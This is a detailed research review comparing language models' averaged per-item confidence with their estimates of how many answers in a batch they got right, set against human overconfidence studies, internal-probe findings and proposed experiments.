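| Batches of ten | 85.1 | 17.9 | 80.1 | 13.2 |
| Batches of five | 91.5 | 23.5 | 83.8 | 17.2 |

The quiz count rose by more than 6 points while accuracy stayed at about 68%. GPT-4o's averaged confidence over the nine sets was at most 91.4%, so its average gap of 5 or 6 points with batches of ten disappears with batches of five.

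Rounding could explain this. If GPT-4o's confidence in each answer is 91%, the expected score on ten questions is 9.1, which rounds down to 9, or 90%. On five questions it is about 4.6, which rounds up to 5, or 100%. The five-question quiz counts did average 99% or more on four of the nine sets, compared with one set when the batches had ten questions. Part of the rise in ECE may also be chance, since scores on smaller batches vary more. Larger batches would reduce both problems, but Xu and colleagues didn't test any, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o's gap would keep growing with 50 questions.

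### Newer models

No experiment on newer models appears to have collected both an estimate of the number of correct answers in a batch and a confidence for each question. However, Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested the empty cell by asking GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for the probability that they would answer a question correctly. After answering, the models gave the probability that their answer was right. There were 1,800 questions each on factual recall, logic and mathematics.

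The models' confidence was better calibrated after they answered than before in nearly every comparison. In one domain, the two commercial models' ECE fell from 29 points before answering to 21 afterward, and the open models' fell from 33 to 28. The largest improvements were in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal that it is harder than it looks. Logic was a partial exception, because the commercial models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better before they answered (73% AUROC) than after.

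Xu and colleagues found the opposite, but the two results don't directly contradict each other. Xu and colleagues varied whether they requested answers along with counts, while Kale varied whether answers were requested along with per-item confidences, so answering might raise errors in one format and reduce them in the other. The models are also about two years apart. In addition, Xu and colleagues asked for only option letters, so the model couldn't work through a problem and reveal its difficulty that way.

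Kale also chose questions so that right answers and wrong answers each made up no more than 65% of a sample. Suppose a model is 90% confident on average and gets 90% of a whole benchmark right. On a sample where it gets at most 65% right, it will look at least 25 points overconfident unless it is less confident about the questions it gets wrong. Answering first gives it another chance to notice those questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that answering helps a model judge individual answers, but weaker evidence about averaged confidence on a representative batch. Kale reports ECE and AUROC instead of average confidence, so his results don't show whether answering raised or lowered the models' estimates.

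*LLM Microscope* made a similar comparison with six small models from 2023 and 2024, using each model's stated confidence to predict whether its answers to trivia questions were right. For Llama-3-8B, the predictions were correct 78.9% of the time when the model had given its answer first and 69.9% when it hadn't, which is no better than always predicting "right". Answering first improved the predictions for four of the six models and worsened them by about a percentage point or less for the other two. These results also don't show the models' average confidence.

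### An experiment that would fill the grid

The three estimates for GPT-4o on the seven harder sets show what the missing cell could settle:

| GPT-4o, seven harder sets | Answers requested | No answers requested |
|---|---|---|
| **Per item, then averaged** | 89% | not measured |
| **Whole batch, one number** | 81% | 75% |

When the model was not asked for answers, its estimated count of correct answers fell by about 6 points. The per-item confidence figure for this condition is missing. If confidence falls equally, it will be about 83%, and the gap between the two formats will be 8 points with or without answers. If it is near 75%, the gap exists only when the model answers. If it is near 89%, answering affects counts but not confidences, and the gap without answers is about 14 points.

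To measure all four cells fairly, an experimenter should put the same ten questions in every prompt and ask for either ten probabilities or one total. Running the per-item prompts again with one question each would show how much seeing the questions together matters. Each cell needs several wordings, perhaps five, that match across formats. For example, "What is the probability that your answer to each question is correct?" could be paired with "How many of your ten answers do you expect to be correct?" The experimenter can then compare the gap between formats with the variation due to wording.

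The request for a total should ask for the expected number of correct answers and allow decimals, which removes most of the rounding. On some batches, the experimenter should ask for the probability of each score from 0 to 10, as Moore and Healy did, and compute the mean. If that mean agrees with the averaged confidence but the plain count doesn't, the gap comes from which number the model reports.

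For the two cells with answers, the model should answer once, and both estimates should be about those answers. The answers must appear in the same place in both formats, because placement strongly affects confidence and could otherwise produce a gap between the estimates that has nothing to do with format. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models gave a confidence for each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the four should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the option appeared as the model's own reply, and to between 135% and 243% when it appeared in the user's message.

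For the two cells without answers, the experimenter has to turn off hidden reasoning and compare the estimates with the model's average accuracy over several separate runs.

Most of these prompts should run in separate conversations, so that one estimate doesn't influence the other. But one condition should ask for both estimates in a single conversation, in both orders, so that the model has the same evidence for each. If the gap disappears there, that would suggest that the model can add up its confidences when they are in the conversation but doesn't do so otherwise.

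The questions should include both random draws from a defined domain and sets that a test-writer selected, and should range from easy to hard, with and without answer options. Batches of 5, 10 and 50 would show whether the gap grows with the number of questions, as it does in people. If the gap varies between batches of ten with a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 batches would measure its mean with a standard error of 1.5 points, enough to distinguish a 5-point gap from zero. The 1,000 questions in those batches would also give the model's accuracy to within about 3 points. With four cells and five wordings, the 100 batches would require 2,000 prompts for each model and question set.

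## Studies that put the same questions to people and chatbots

A fair comparison between people's estimates and a model's requires both to answer the same questions. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ran five such studies between November 2023 and March 2025. They asked people and chatbots to rate their confidence in each answer and to estimate how many questions they had answered correctly. For each study, they used the most advanced free version of each chatbot at the time. They typed the prompts by hand into the public chat websites, with default settings.

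### Five tasks

In the first study, participants predicted the winner of every National Football League (NFL) game over ten weeks, after seeing each team's record and earlier results. In the second, they predicted the winners of nine Academy Awards on the day before the ceremony, choosing among five nominees for each. In the third, they played a game like Pictionary, naming what amateur artists had tried to draw in 20 seconds.

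The fourth study used trivia questions with two possible answers. The researchers wrote questions whose answers would be hard to find online. One was whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (the true number was 69). The fifth study used questions about grades, course ratings and bookstore prices at an unnamed university, with answers taken from unpublished data.

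| Task | People | Chatbots | Runs of each | Questions | Confidence scale | When they estimated the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL games | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5, Bard | 9 and 10 | 12–16 a week | 50–100% | After |
| Academy Awards | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 15 | 9 | 20–100% | After |
| Sketches | 164 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 | 20 | 0–100% | Before and after |
| Trivia | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 | 22 | 50–100% | Before and after |
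| University | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 | 30, in three rounds | 50–100% | Before all rounds and after each |

Participants stated their confidence right after each answer and estimated their total score at the end. For the NFL games and the awards, they did both before anyone knew the results. In the other three studies, participants also forecast their total score after a short practice round in which they learned the right answers. They had not yet seen any of the main questions, so this forecast is not an answer-free estimate. They received no feedback on the main questions.

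### What the published results measure

Cash and colleagues report two kinds of accuracy, neither of which uses the averaged item confidence. They measure absolute accuracy as the absolute difference between the estimated total and the score for each person or run. They measure relative accuracy with AUROC, which uses the item confidences only to test whether right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones. Cash describes the same division in *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast episode about the studies. When the researchers call a chatbot overconfident, they therefore mean that it overestimated its total score.

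The article doesn't give the average confidence for any group, but it refers readers to a supplement for the mean confidence in each word or question in the last three studies. This table shows the totals and scores converted to percentages of the questions.

| | Averaged confidence | Total estimated before | Total estimated after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NFL games** | | | | |
| People | not reported | not collected | 58.7 | 60.6 |
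| ChatGPT-3.5 | not reported | not collected | 67.1 | 66.4 |
| Bard | not reported | not collected | 65.7 | 56.7 |
| **Academy Awards** | | | | |
| People | not reported | not collected | 47.7 | 40.6 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | not reported | not collected | 64.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | not reported | not collected | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| **Sketches** | | | | |
| People | not reported | 65.5 | 64.4 | 61.9 |
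| ChatGPT-4 | not reported | 66.2 | 80.4 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | not reported | 50.2 | 72.0 | 4.7 |
| **Trivia** | | | | |
| People | not reported | 50.7 | 44.0 | 52.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | not reported | 77.9 | 78.2 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | not reported | 67.1 | 74.9 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | not reported | 64.1 | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | not reported | 67.1 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| **University** | | | | |
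| People | not reported | 59.9 | 55.7 | 51.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | not reported | 75.6 | 76.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | not reported | 59.2 | 67.5 | 55.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not reported | 63.1 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | not reported | 60.1 | 58.3 | 47.0 |

No row has both numbers needed to calculate an exact confidence-frequency gap, but the response scale sets a minimum gap for people in the trivia study. They could not state a confidence below 50%, so their average confidence was at least 50%. They later estimated that they had answered 44.0% of the questions correctly, which makes their gap at least 6 points, in the usual human direction. Blind guessing would have produced about 11 right answers out of 22, but they estimated 9.7, perhaps because they left out lucky guesses. None of the chatbots' estimated totals fell below the bottom of its confidence scale, so the table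 doesn't show the direction of any chatbot's gap.

The totals limit what the missing averages could show. Of the 14 totals that chatbots gave after answering, 12 were above the score. When a total is too high, an averaged confidence above it is even further from the score. ChatGPT-4o gave a total of 78% after the trivia questions and scored 63%, so its averaged confidence was closer to the score only if it was below the total, the reverse of the human pattern. Sonnet was the exception in the trivia study because its total was 5 points too low, so an averaged confidence less than 10 points above the total would have been closer. For people in the same study, averaged confidence was the better estimate if it was below about 61%.

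### Chatbot totals that barely follow the score

The totals that chatbots gave after answering were all between 58% and 80%, while their scores ranged from 5% to 73%. On average, the totals missed the scores in the table by about 14.5 points. They did no better than a fixed estimate of 69%, the average of the totals across models and tasks, which would have missed by about 14 points on average. Leaving out Gemini's sketches, where the score was lowest, reduces both average misses to about 10 points. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama models that estimated eight right answers out of ten on both easy and hard questions.

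People's average estimated totals followed their scores more closely, missing by about 5 points on average across the five studies. But each average covers at least a hundred people, whose overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The typical individual missed by 12 to 18 points, depending on the task.

Of the five sets, the NFL games are the closest to a representative one, because participants predicted every game and nobody selected games for being misleading. People's estimated totals were only 1.9 points too low, compared with 18.5 points on the representative questions in the first Konstanz experiment. The length of the series may partly explain the difference, since the Konstanz students usually judged 50 answers at a time and the football participants about 15. The Konstanz students also answered factual questions, while the football participants predicted future games, so someone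 who lowers their estimate after remembering hard quizzes would have less reason to do so here.

### Estimates before and after answering

In the sketch game, both chatbots became more overconfident after playing. ChatGPT-4 predicted it would get 13.2 out of 20 right, got 12.5, and then estimated it had got 16.1. Gemini predicted 10.0, got 0.9, and then estimated 14.4. People predicted 13.1, got 12.4, and then estimated 12.9.

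Even Gemini's forecast is hard to justify, because it came after five practice sketches with the right answers shown. If those were as hard for Gemini as the other 20, it would have missed all five in about 79% of its runs. Yet on average it predicted that it would name half of the next 20. Its item confidences were more informative than its totals, with an AUROC of 74%, so the few sketches it named correctly tended to get higher confidence than the ones it missed. That figure is uncertain because Gemini named only about 28 of 600 sketches correctly, but it illustrates that a model can rank its answers fairly well while overestimating its total by 67 points.

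People improved less than the contrast with Gemini suggests. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, a poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie on the first three studies, reports that the drop in people's overestimation was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The typical error did fall significantly, from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. People's estimates were also less spread out after the game, so some of that improvement probably came from people with very high or very low forecasts moving toward the middle.

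In the trivia study, people forecast 11.2 right answers and got 11.5, but afterward estimated that they had got only 9.7. ChatGPT, Gemini and Haiku overestimated their scores both before and after answering, while Sonnet underestimated its score both times. Typical error fell from the first estimate to the second only for the two Claude models, from 2.15 questions to 1.44 for Sonnet and from 2.50 to 2.07 for Haiku. It stayed at about 3.4 for ChatGPT and rose from 4.94 to 6.65 for Gemini.

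Sonnet did not improve again on the university questions. Its forecast was nearly right, but its later estimate was too high, and its typical error rose from 1.08 questions to 1.50. Haiku's error fell again, from 3.98 to 3.64, making it the only chatbot to improve in both studies. ChatGPT's and Gemini's errors grew. People's error fell from 4.84 to 4.28, but the change narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

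### Whether anyone learned from answering

Cash and colleagues suggest that people have cues that chatbots lack, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. A person who struggles through 20 sketches can feel that the game is going badly, even without feedback. The researchers conclude that most of the chatbots failed to learn from their own performance. In the Carnegie Mellon University news article *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel quotes Cash's example of how people typically adjust, in which a person forecasts 18 right answers, gets 15, and afterward estimates about 16.

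The direction of the changes suggests that learning may not be needed to explain the results. This table shows how far each average estimate moved between the forecast and the later total, in percentage points:

| Change after answering | Sketches | Trivia | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1 | −7 | −4 |
| ChatGPT | +14 | 0 | +1 |
| Gemini | +22 | +8 | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | +4 | +4 |
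| Claude Haiku | not tested | −5 | −2 |

People lowered their estimates every time. This made their average estimate more accurate on the sketches and the university questions, where the forecast had been too high, and less accurate on the trivia questions, where it had been about right. Sonnet raised its estimate by 4 points both times, which made it more accurate when the forecast had been too low and less accurate when the forecast had been nearly correct. Haiku lowered its estimate both times, after forecasts that were too high. A fixed habit of revising upward or downward would produce all of these average improvements and declines, even if nobody noticed anything about their own performance.

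Evidence of learning from answering would have to come from differences within a group. People who did badly should lower their estimates more than people who did well, and a chatbot should lower its estimates more in bad runs than in good ones. The trivia questions were a poor test of this in people, because their scores differed by no more than luck would explain (the standard deviation was 2.2 questions, slightly less than coin tossing would produce) and they had no measurable sense of which answers were right (their AUROC was 50%). They could have learned only that they were guessing, which is a reason to estimate 11 rather than 9.7.

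The item confidences may also have raised the chatbots' later totals. By the time a chatbot estimated a total, its conversation already contained its stated confidence in each answer. If ChatGPT-4's confidences in its sketches averaged about 80%, adding them up would give 16 out of 20, which is the total it estimated. In that case, its estimate rose because the forecast and the later total came from different information, not because it misjudged how the game had gone. If chatbots do build their totals this way, the design would hide a gap between average confidence and estimated frequency that might appear if the total came first.

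The Konstanz students also gave their item confidences before their totals, and they still showed a large gap. But a student would have had to remember 50 confidences, while a chatbot has all of its earlier replies in the conversation. An experimenter could measure how much the item confidences influence the totals by leaving them out of half the runs. If the totals were just as high without them, the confidences would not be the cause. A weaker test would be to check in the raw runs whether the total is higher when the confidences are higher.

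### A hundred runs of one chatbot

Cash and colleagues treat each run of a chatbot as one participant, though they acknowledge that runs are less independent than people are. The spread of Gemini's trivia scores gives an idea of how much less. Gemini got 44.6% of the questions right on average. If it had a 44.6% chance of getting each question right in every run, its scores would have a standard deviation of 2.3 questions. The actual standard deviation was 1.06, most likely because Gemini gave the same answers to most questions from run to run.

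A hundred such runs give a precise measure of accuracy on these 22 questions but little information about accuracy on other trivia. For a chatbot that always gives the same answers and gets 73% of them right, the standard error from the choice of 22 questions is about 9 points. Sonnet's later estimate of its trivia total was 5 points below its actual score. That difference is highly statistically significant (t = −7.84), but the test accounts only for variation between runs on the same questions. With another 22 questions, Sonnet might have overestimated its score, as it did after the university questions a few weeks later. Gemini's 30-point overestimate on the trivia questions is harder to explain by the choice of questions because it is so large.

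The lack of variety in chatbots' estimates also affects the comparison with people. Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of absolute accuracy, and the chatbots were more accurate in 13, equally accurate in 4 and less accurate in 7. But some people are habitually cautious and others bold, which raises the average human error, whereas a single chatbot gives much the same estimate every time. ChatGPT-3.5's weekly NFL estimates had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, compared with 17 for people's, and missed by an average of 9.4 points, compared with 15.7. Over 15 games, luck alone would make even an ideal forecast miss by about 10 points, so ChatGPT's estimates were as accurate as could be expected. However, an estimate of two-thirds every week would have been just as accurate.

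The researchers also infer that technological advances had apparently not improved the chatbots' ability to judge themselves. But their design can't separate the effect of the version from that of the task, because no two versions of a chatbot did the same task. ChatGPT-3.5 predicted games and awards, ChatGPT-4 named sketches, and ChatGPT-4o answered the trivia and university questions. Better self-judgment in a newer version could have gone unnoticed if performance on its task was harder to judge.

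The same questions did not always mislead both people and chatbots. In the sketch game, the words people were most overconfident about were nearly always the ones ChatGPT was most overconfident about, with a correlation of 0.91. On the trivia questions, no correlation between people and a chatbot was above 0.11. On the university questions, the correlations were between 0.51 and 0.67. This complicates extending the Konstanz theory to models. A question-writer can choose questions that mislead people but not a chatbot, so the same set of questions may be a selected sample for people and close to a representative one for a model.

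### Newer comparisons

No later study appears to have repeated this design or collected both an estimated total and item confidences from people and newer chatbots on the same questions. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey apparently citing these five studies, describes the failure to adjust estimates after a task as a limitation not observed in humans. This overstates the contrast, because people moved away from a nearly perfect forecast in the trivia study, and Haiku's error fell in both studies that included it.

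Newer models do seem to judge their accuracy on individual questions better after answering them. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), models stated their confidence before and after solving each problem, and the later ratings were generally better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most clearly in mathematics, where its AUROC rose from 50% to 79%. The gains in factual recall were modest. Kale found the same general pattern.

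These results don't overturn the earlier ones, because the models were estimating different things. Before solving a problem, Sonnet 4.6 had read it and was judging only that problem, while the chatbots in the sketch, trivia and university studies were forecasting a total for questions they had not seen. Attempting the task also reveals less in some studies than in others. A chatbot learns almost nothing from guessing the price of a jacket in a university bookstore, unlike a model that works through a mathematics problem. Asking for totals before and after a set of mathematics problems would show whether the benefit of answering extends from single questions to a whole batch.

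## Indirect evidence from per-item confidence and from inside the models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded only models' confidence in single answers, or looked inside models for the source of that confidence. None asked a model how many answers in a batch it had gotten right, so they can't show whether models have a confidence-frequency gap. They measure averaged confidence, or test something that might make it differ from a direct estimate. They can still show when a lower estimate of the number correct would be more accurate.

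### Averaged confidence and accuracy in 11 models

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. BoolQ is true-or-false trivia, SciQ is science questions, SAT-EN is reading comprehension from a college entrance exam, and LSAT-AR is logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. In LifeEval, which the researchers created, a model guesses the age at which an American will die and gives the probability that the guess is correct to within a certain number of years. In HaluEval, the model rates answers that the researchers supply, about half of them false, although the prompt describes them as the model's own.

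The table gives the averages for all 11 models in percent, followed by each model's averaged confidence minus its accuracy in percentage points.

| | BoolQ | SciQ | SAT-EN | LSAT-AR | LifeEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, all models** | 82 | 96 | 94 | 59 | 53 | 52 |
| **Averaged confidence, all models** | 92 | 91 | 82 | 84 | 61 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +12 | −5 | −14 | +39 | −1 | +8 |
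| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8 | −5 | −16 | +26 | −4 | +44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +11 | −4 | −7 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| o3 | −3 | −15 | −22 | −15 | 0 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +14 | −2 | −6 | +1 | 0 | +8 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | +12 | −10 | −21 | +38 | +27 | +37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +10 | −11 | −22 | +29 | +10 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +8 | −5 | −14 | +50 | +5 | +24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +15 | −3 | −10 | +1 | +10 | +8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +12 | −1 | −6 | +51 | +19 | +12 |
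| Llama 3.1 8B | +17 | +3 | +2 | +55 | +11 | +19 |

Michael and colleagues report that the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Weighting their printed results by the number of questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, but confidence exceeds accuracy by 9 points either way.

That average hides large errors in both directions. On the 86 LSAT-AR puzzles, four of the models got 95% to 97% right and the other seven got 29% to 45% right. Averaged confidence was 94% in the first group and 78% in the second, a gap of 16 points, compared with a 59-point gap in accuracy. On SciQ and SAT-EN, where nearly every answer was right, every model except the smallest was underconfident.

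Some of the underconfidence may come from the response format. On the multiple-choice sets, the models had to divide 100% among all the options, so a model that gave each of three wrong options a few percent could not give the fourth 99%. This can't be the whole explanation, because LSAT-AR used the same format and produced the largest overconfidence.

LifeEval is the best test of whether misleading questions cause the overconfidence, because the researchers changed the difficulty without changing the topic. They used official life tables to compute the true chance that each guess would be right. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The questions contained no tricks, so models can be overconfident on hard questions even when those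 questions aren't misleading. The five models marketed as reasoning models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty much better than the other six. The correlation between their confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others. Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the tables, since about 71% of DeepSeek-R1's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies clearly used specific values from them. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did, and its averaged confidence was within 2 points of its accuracy.

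These results limit how much a lower total could help, because it is closer to accuracy only where averaged confidence is too high by more than half the difference between the total and the averaged confidence. Suppose each model's total were 8 points below its averaged confidence, as GPT-4o's was on Xu and colleagues' harder sets. Excluding HaluEval, the total would be closer to accuracy in 24 of the 55 combinations of model and question set, and the averaged confidence would be closer in the other 31. The total would be closer in 17 of 30 combinations for the six ordinary chat models, but in only 7 of 25 for the five reasoning models and in none for o3. Real totals wouldn't be lower by the same amount everywhere, and a model that lowered its total only on hard batches would do better than this.

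### Much larger excesses in small models

On hard questions, small models can be so overconfident that almost any lower estimate of their total score would be more accurate than their averaged confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models with 3.2 to 7.6 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The models answered with a single letter and then stated their confidence. They got 16% to 29% right, where guessing would give 10%. Their averaged confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy, so even an estimate of 0% would have been closer for all five models.

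The probabilities that the same models gave to their chosen letters were 25 to 60 points lower than their stated confidence, so their internal computations reflected more doubt than that confidence suggested. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models of about this size stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Averaging such numbers gives nearly the same accuracy forecast for every batch, and on a hard batch that forecast exceeds actual accuracy by roughly the share of wrong answers.

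These are small models answering questions they mostly get wrong, so their excess confidence is weak evidence about a frontier model on ordinary questions. Marking errors can also make a model look overconfident. When Meyer and colleagues marked trivia answers by matching them to a list of accepted replies, DeepSeek Flash appeared to get 86% right and Claude Sonnet 5 88%. After the researchers inspected the answers marked wrong and dropped one disputed question, the figures were 91% and 92%. An average confidence that matched the corrected accuracy would have looked 4 or 5 points too high under the original marking.

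### How far wording moves stated confidence

Any cause of the gap has to produce a larger difference than rephrasing the question does. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for confidence either with an instruction to state a decimal between 0 and 1 or with a question asking for a percentage. Between the two wordings, the excess on MMLU-Pro changed by less than 3 points for Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, but it rose by 9 points for Phi-4-mini and fell from 60 to 32 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

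Much of Llama's drop may not be due to the wording. The researchers counted only prompts for which they could read a confidence in at least 80% of the replies. Three versions of the question met that threshold with the first wording and only one with the second, so the two averages cover different prompts. The other models' stability isn't very reassuring either, because their averaged confidences were already above 90% and had little room to rise.

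Unreadable replies alone can distort an average of per-item confidence. Mistral gave a readable confidence in 0.2% of its replies on one version of a task that asks whether film reviews are positive or negative, and in 94% on another version. An average that leaves out most of the batch isn't a forecast for the whole batch. A direct estimate of the total number correct avoids this problem, because the model needs to give only one readable number.

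*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was fairly stable when the scale or individual words in the prompt changed, and less stable when models had to choose among verbal expressions of confidence. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were more sensitive. But the paper judges stability partly by the correlation between confidences under different wordings, which would not fall if a wording raised every confidence equally.

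*Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that confidences on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidences on the usual scale from 0 to 100. A count of correct answers in a batch of 20 also falls between 0 and 20, so if such counts turned out to be more accurate than averaged percentages, the cause might be the coarser scale rather than judging the batch as a whole. Asking for per-item confidences from 0 to 20 as well would remove this difference in scale.

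### Attachment to the model's own answer

One possible cause of a gap is that a model is more confident in an answer simply because it appears as the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models' confidences in four mutually exclusive options had a higher total when the options appeared as the model's own replies than when they appeared in the user's message.

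When the six open models in the study gave percentages, their confidence in an option was 18 points higher on average if it was presented as their own answer. The difference was under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 35 points for Qwen3 30B, and 11 points for GPT-5.2, the one commercial model. The effect doesn't depend on having options to choose from, because it was also about 17 points when the models saw the MMLU questions without them and 10 points on school mathematics problems.

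The size of the effect is uncertain because the two prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct, and the other asks about "the answer". Attachment also explains at most part of the overconfidence, since even the confidence ratings for options in the user's message totaled well over 100%.

If a model's attachment to its own answers causes a confidence-frequency gap, it must raise confidence in single answers more than it raises the estimated number of correct answers. That is plausible, because asking about one answer draws attention to it in a way that asking about ten doesn't. After answering, the model would then be too confident in each answer and estimate a somewhat lower total than those confidences imply. If it made both estimates without answering first, it would have no answers to be attached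 to, so both estimates should be lower and the gap should shrink or disappear.

Xu and colleagues got lower counts when they didn't ask for answers, which fits this prediction. But the lower counts also suggest that answering inflates totals, and the more it does, the smaller the gap that attachment can explain. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the total after answering was even higher than the averaged confidence.

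An experimenter could test this by having a model answer ten questions and then moving the answers into the user's message, with the same wording in both conditions. If attachment causes the gap, the averaged confidence should fall more than the estimated total. If both fall equally, attachment makes the model overconfident but doesn't explain why the formats differ. If the gap is just as large when the model gives no answers, attachment can't be the main cause.

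### A confidence signal that forms during answering

Answering may also give a model new information. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for that information in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. It got 75.5% right the first time and 79.2% the second.

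The researchers also recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to predict the model's later behavior from these numbers. The activations at the line break just after the answer were the most informative. The model processes this token before the request to check the answer, so the request cannot have affected those activations.

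| What the probe predicted | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the best prediction from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would accept its answer | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Whether it would change a wrong answer | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Whether a changed answer would be right | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The last column combines what a user could observe, such as the stated confidence and the token probabilities. The probe did better in every row, so the model's stated confidence leaves out some of what it has computed. But the probe was much better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether a correction would succeed. Its score of 0.61 for predicting successful corrections is only a little better than chance.

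An experiment that altered the model's activations suggests that the model uses this signal. When the researchers scrambled the answer's representation, the model almost completely lost its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing only the signal at the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

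An earlier paper from the same group, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), found that Gemma gathers its confidence from the answer's tokens, stores it just after the answer and reads it out when prompted. If models work this way, one that has answered ten questions has ten stored signals to draw on when it estimates how many it got right, so its estimate should closely follow its per-item confidences.

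The direction of any gap would depend on how the model combined the signals. Averaging them would produce no gap, but counting the answers it would accept could give too high a total. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, or about 91% of all answers. Its ECE was 13 points, so its averaged confidence was at most about 89%. Counting accepted answers would therefore have given a total about 15 points above its accuracy and slightly above its averaged confidence, the reverse of the human gap.

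*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the stored signal is a good forecast of accuracy. In Gemma 4, probes placed just after the answer predicted whether the model would later withhold that answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Adding up such signals would mostly forecast how many answers the model would not withhold.

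Without answers, the stored signals wouldn't exist and the model would have to estimate from the questions alone, so its total should follow its accuracy less closely. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, however, GPT-4o's total followed accuracy more closely when the prompt requested no answers. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, also found evidence that the questions alone are informative. They trained probes on a model's activations after it had read a question but before it had produced any output. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted whether the model's answer would be right, and did so better than the confidence the models stated in advance.

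The two signals seem to be different. Kumaran and colleagues trained a separate probe for how reliably Gemma could answer each question, and it relied on an almost unrelated pattern of activations. Before answering, a model may therefore have useful information about its chances of being right, but not the information it gets from looking back at an answer. Researchers still dispute how much looking back contributes to stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites work by Seo and colleagues in which stated confidence could be largely independent of the answer the model was rating.

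The clearest test would be to have an open model answer ten questions, alter the stored signals by replacing the activations at the end of some of the answers and just after them, and then ask for its confidence in each answer and its estimate of the total number correct. If the item confidences changed but the total didn't, the model could not be building its total from these signals.

### Knowledge of a track record

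In Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory, people estimate how many questions they got right from how they did on earlier tests. A language model has no memory of earlier tests, but its training data may contain claims about how well such models do, and a researcher can give it a record of its own results. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026), Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained models on thousands of past questions, each marked with whether a particular model had answered it correctly. The trained models then predicted which new questions that model would get right.

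Training on a model's track record made predictions of whether its answers were correct much better calibrated. Before training, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence in answers by Gemma 3 27B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16 points. After training on Gemma's record, with confidence measured instead by the probability of replying "yes", its ECE was below 4 points, so its average confidence was also within 4 points of Gemma's accuracy. Adding five similar past questions and their results to the prompt lowered the ECE of the larger Qwen3-32B from about 17 points to 12 but hardly helped Qwen3-8B.

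A model trained on records from one kind of test can be poorly calibrated on another, much as quiz experience seems to have misled the Konstanz students about city sizes. After training on MMLU records, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of more than 10 points on trivia questions. Adjusting its confidences with results from 5% of the trivia questions reduced the ECE to about 3 points.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model predicts its own results better than another model does. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. When the models were also given Llama's answers, Qwen's predictions were more accurate, which the researchers attribute to Qwen being able to answer more of the questions correctly.

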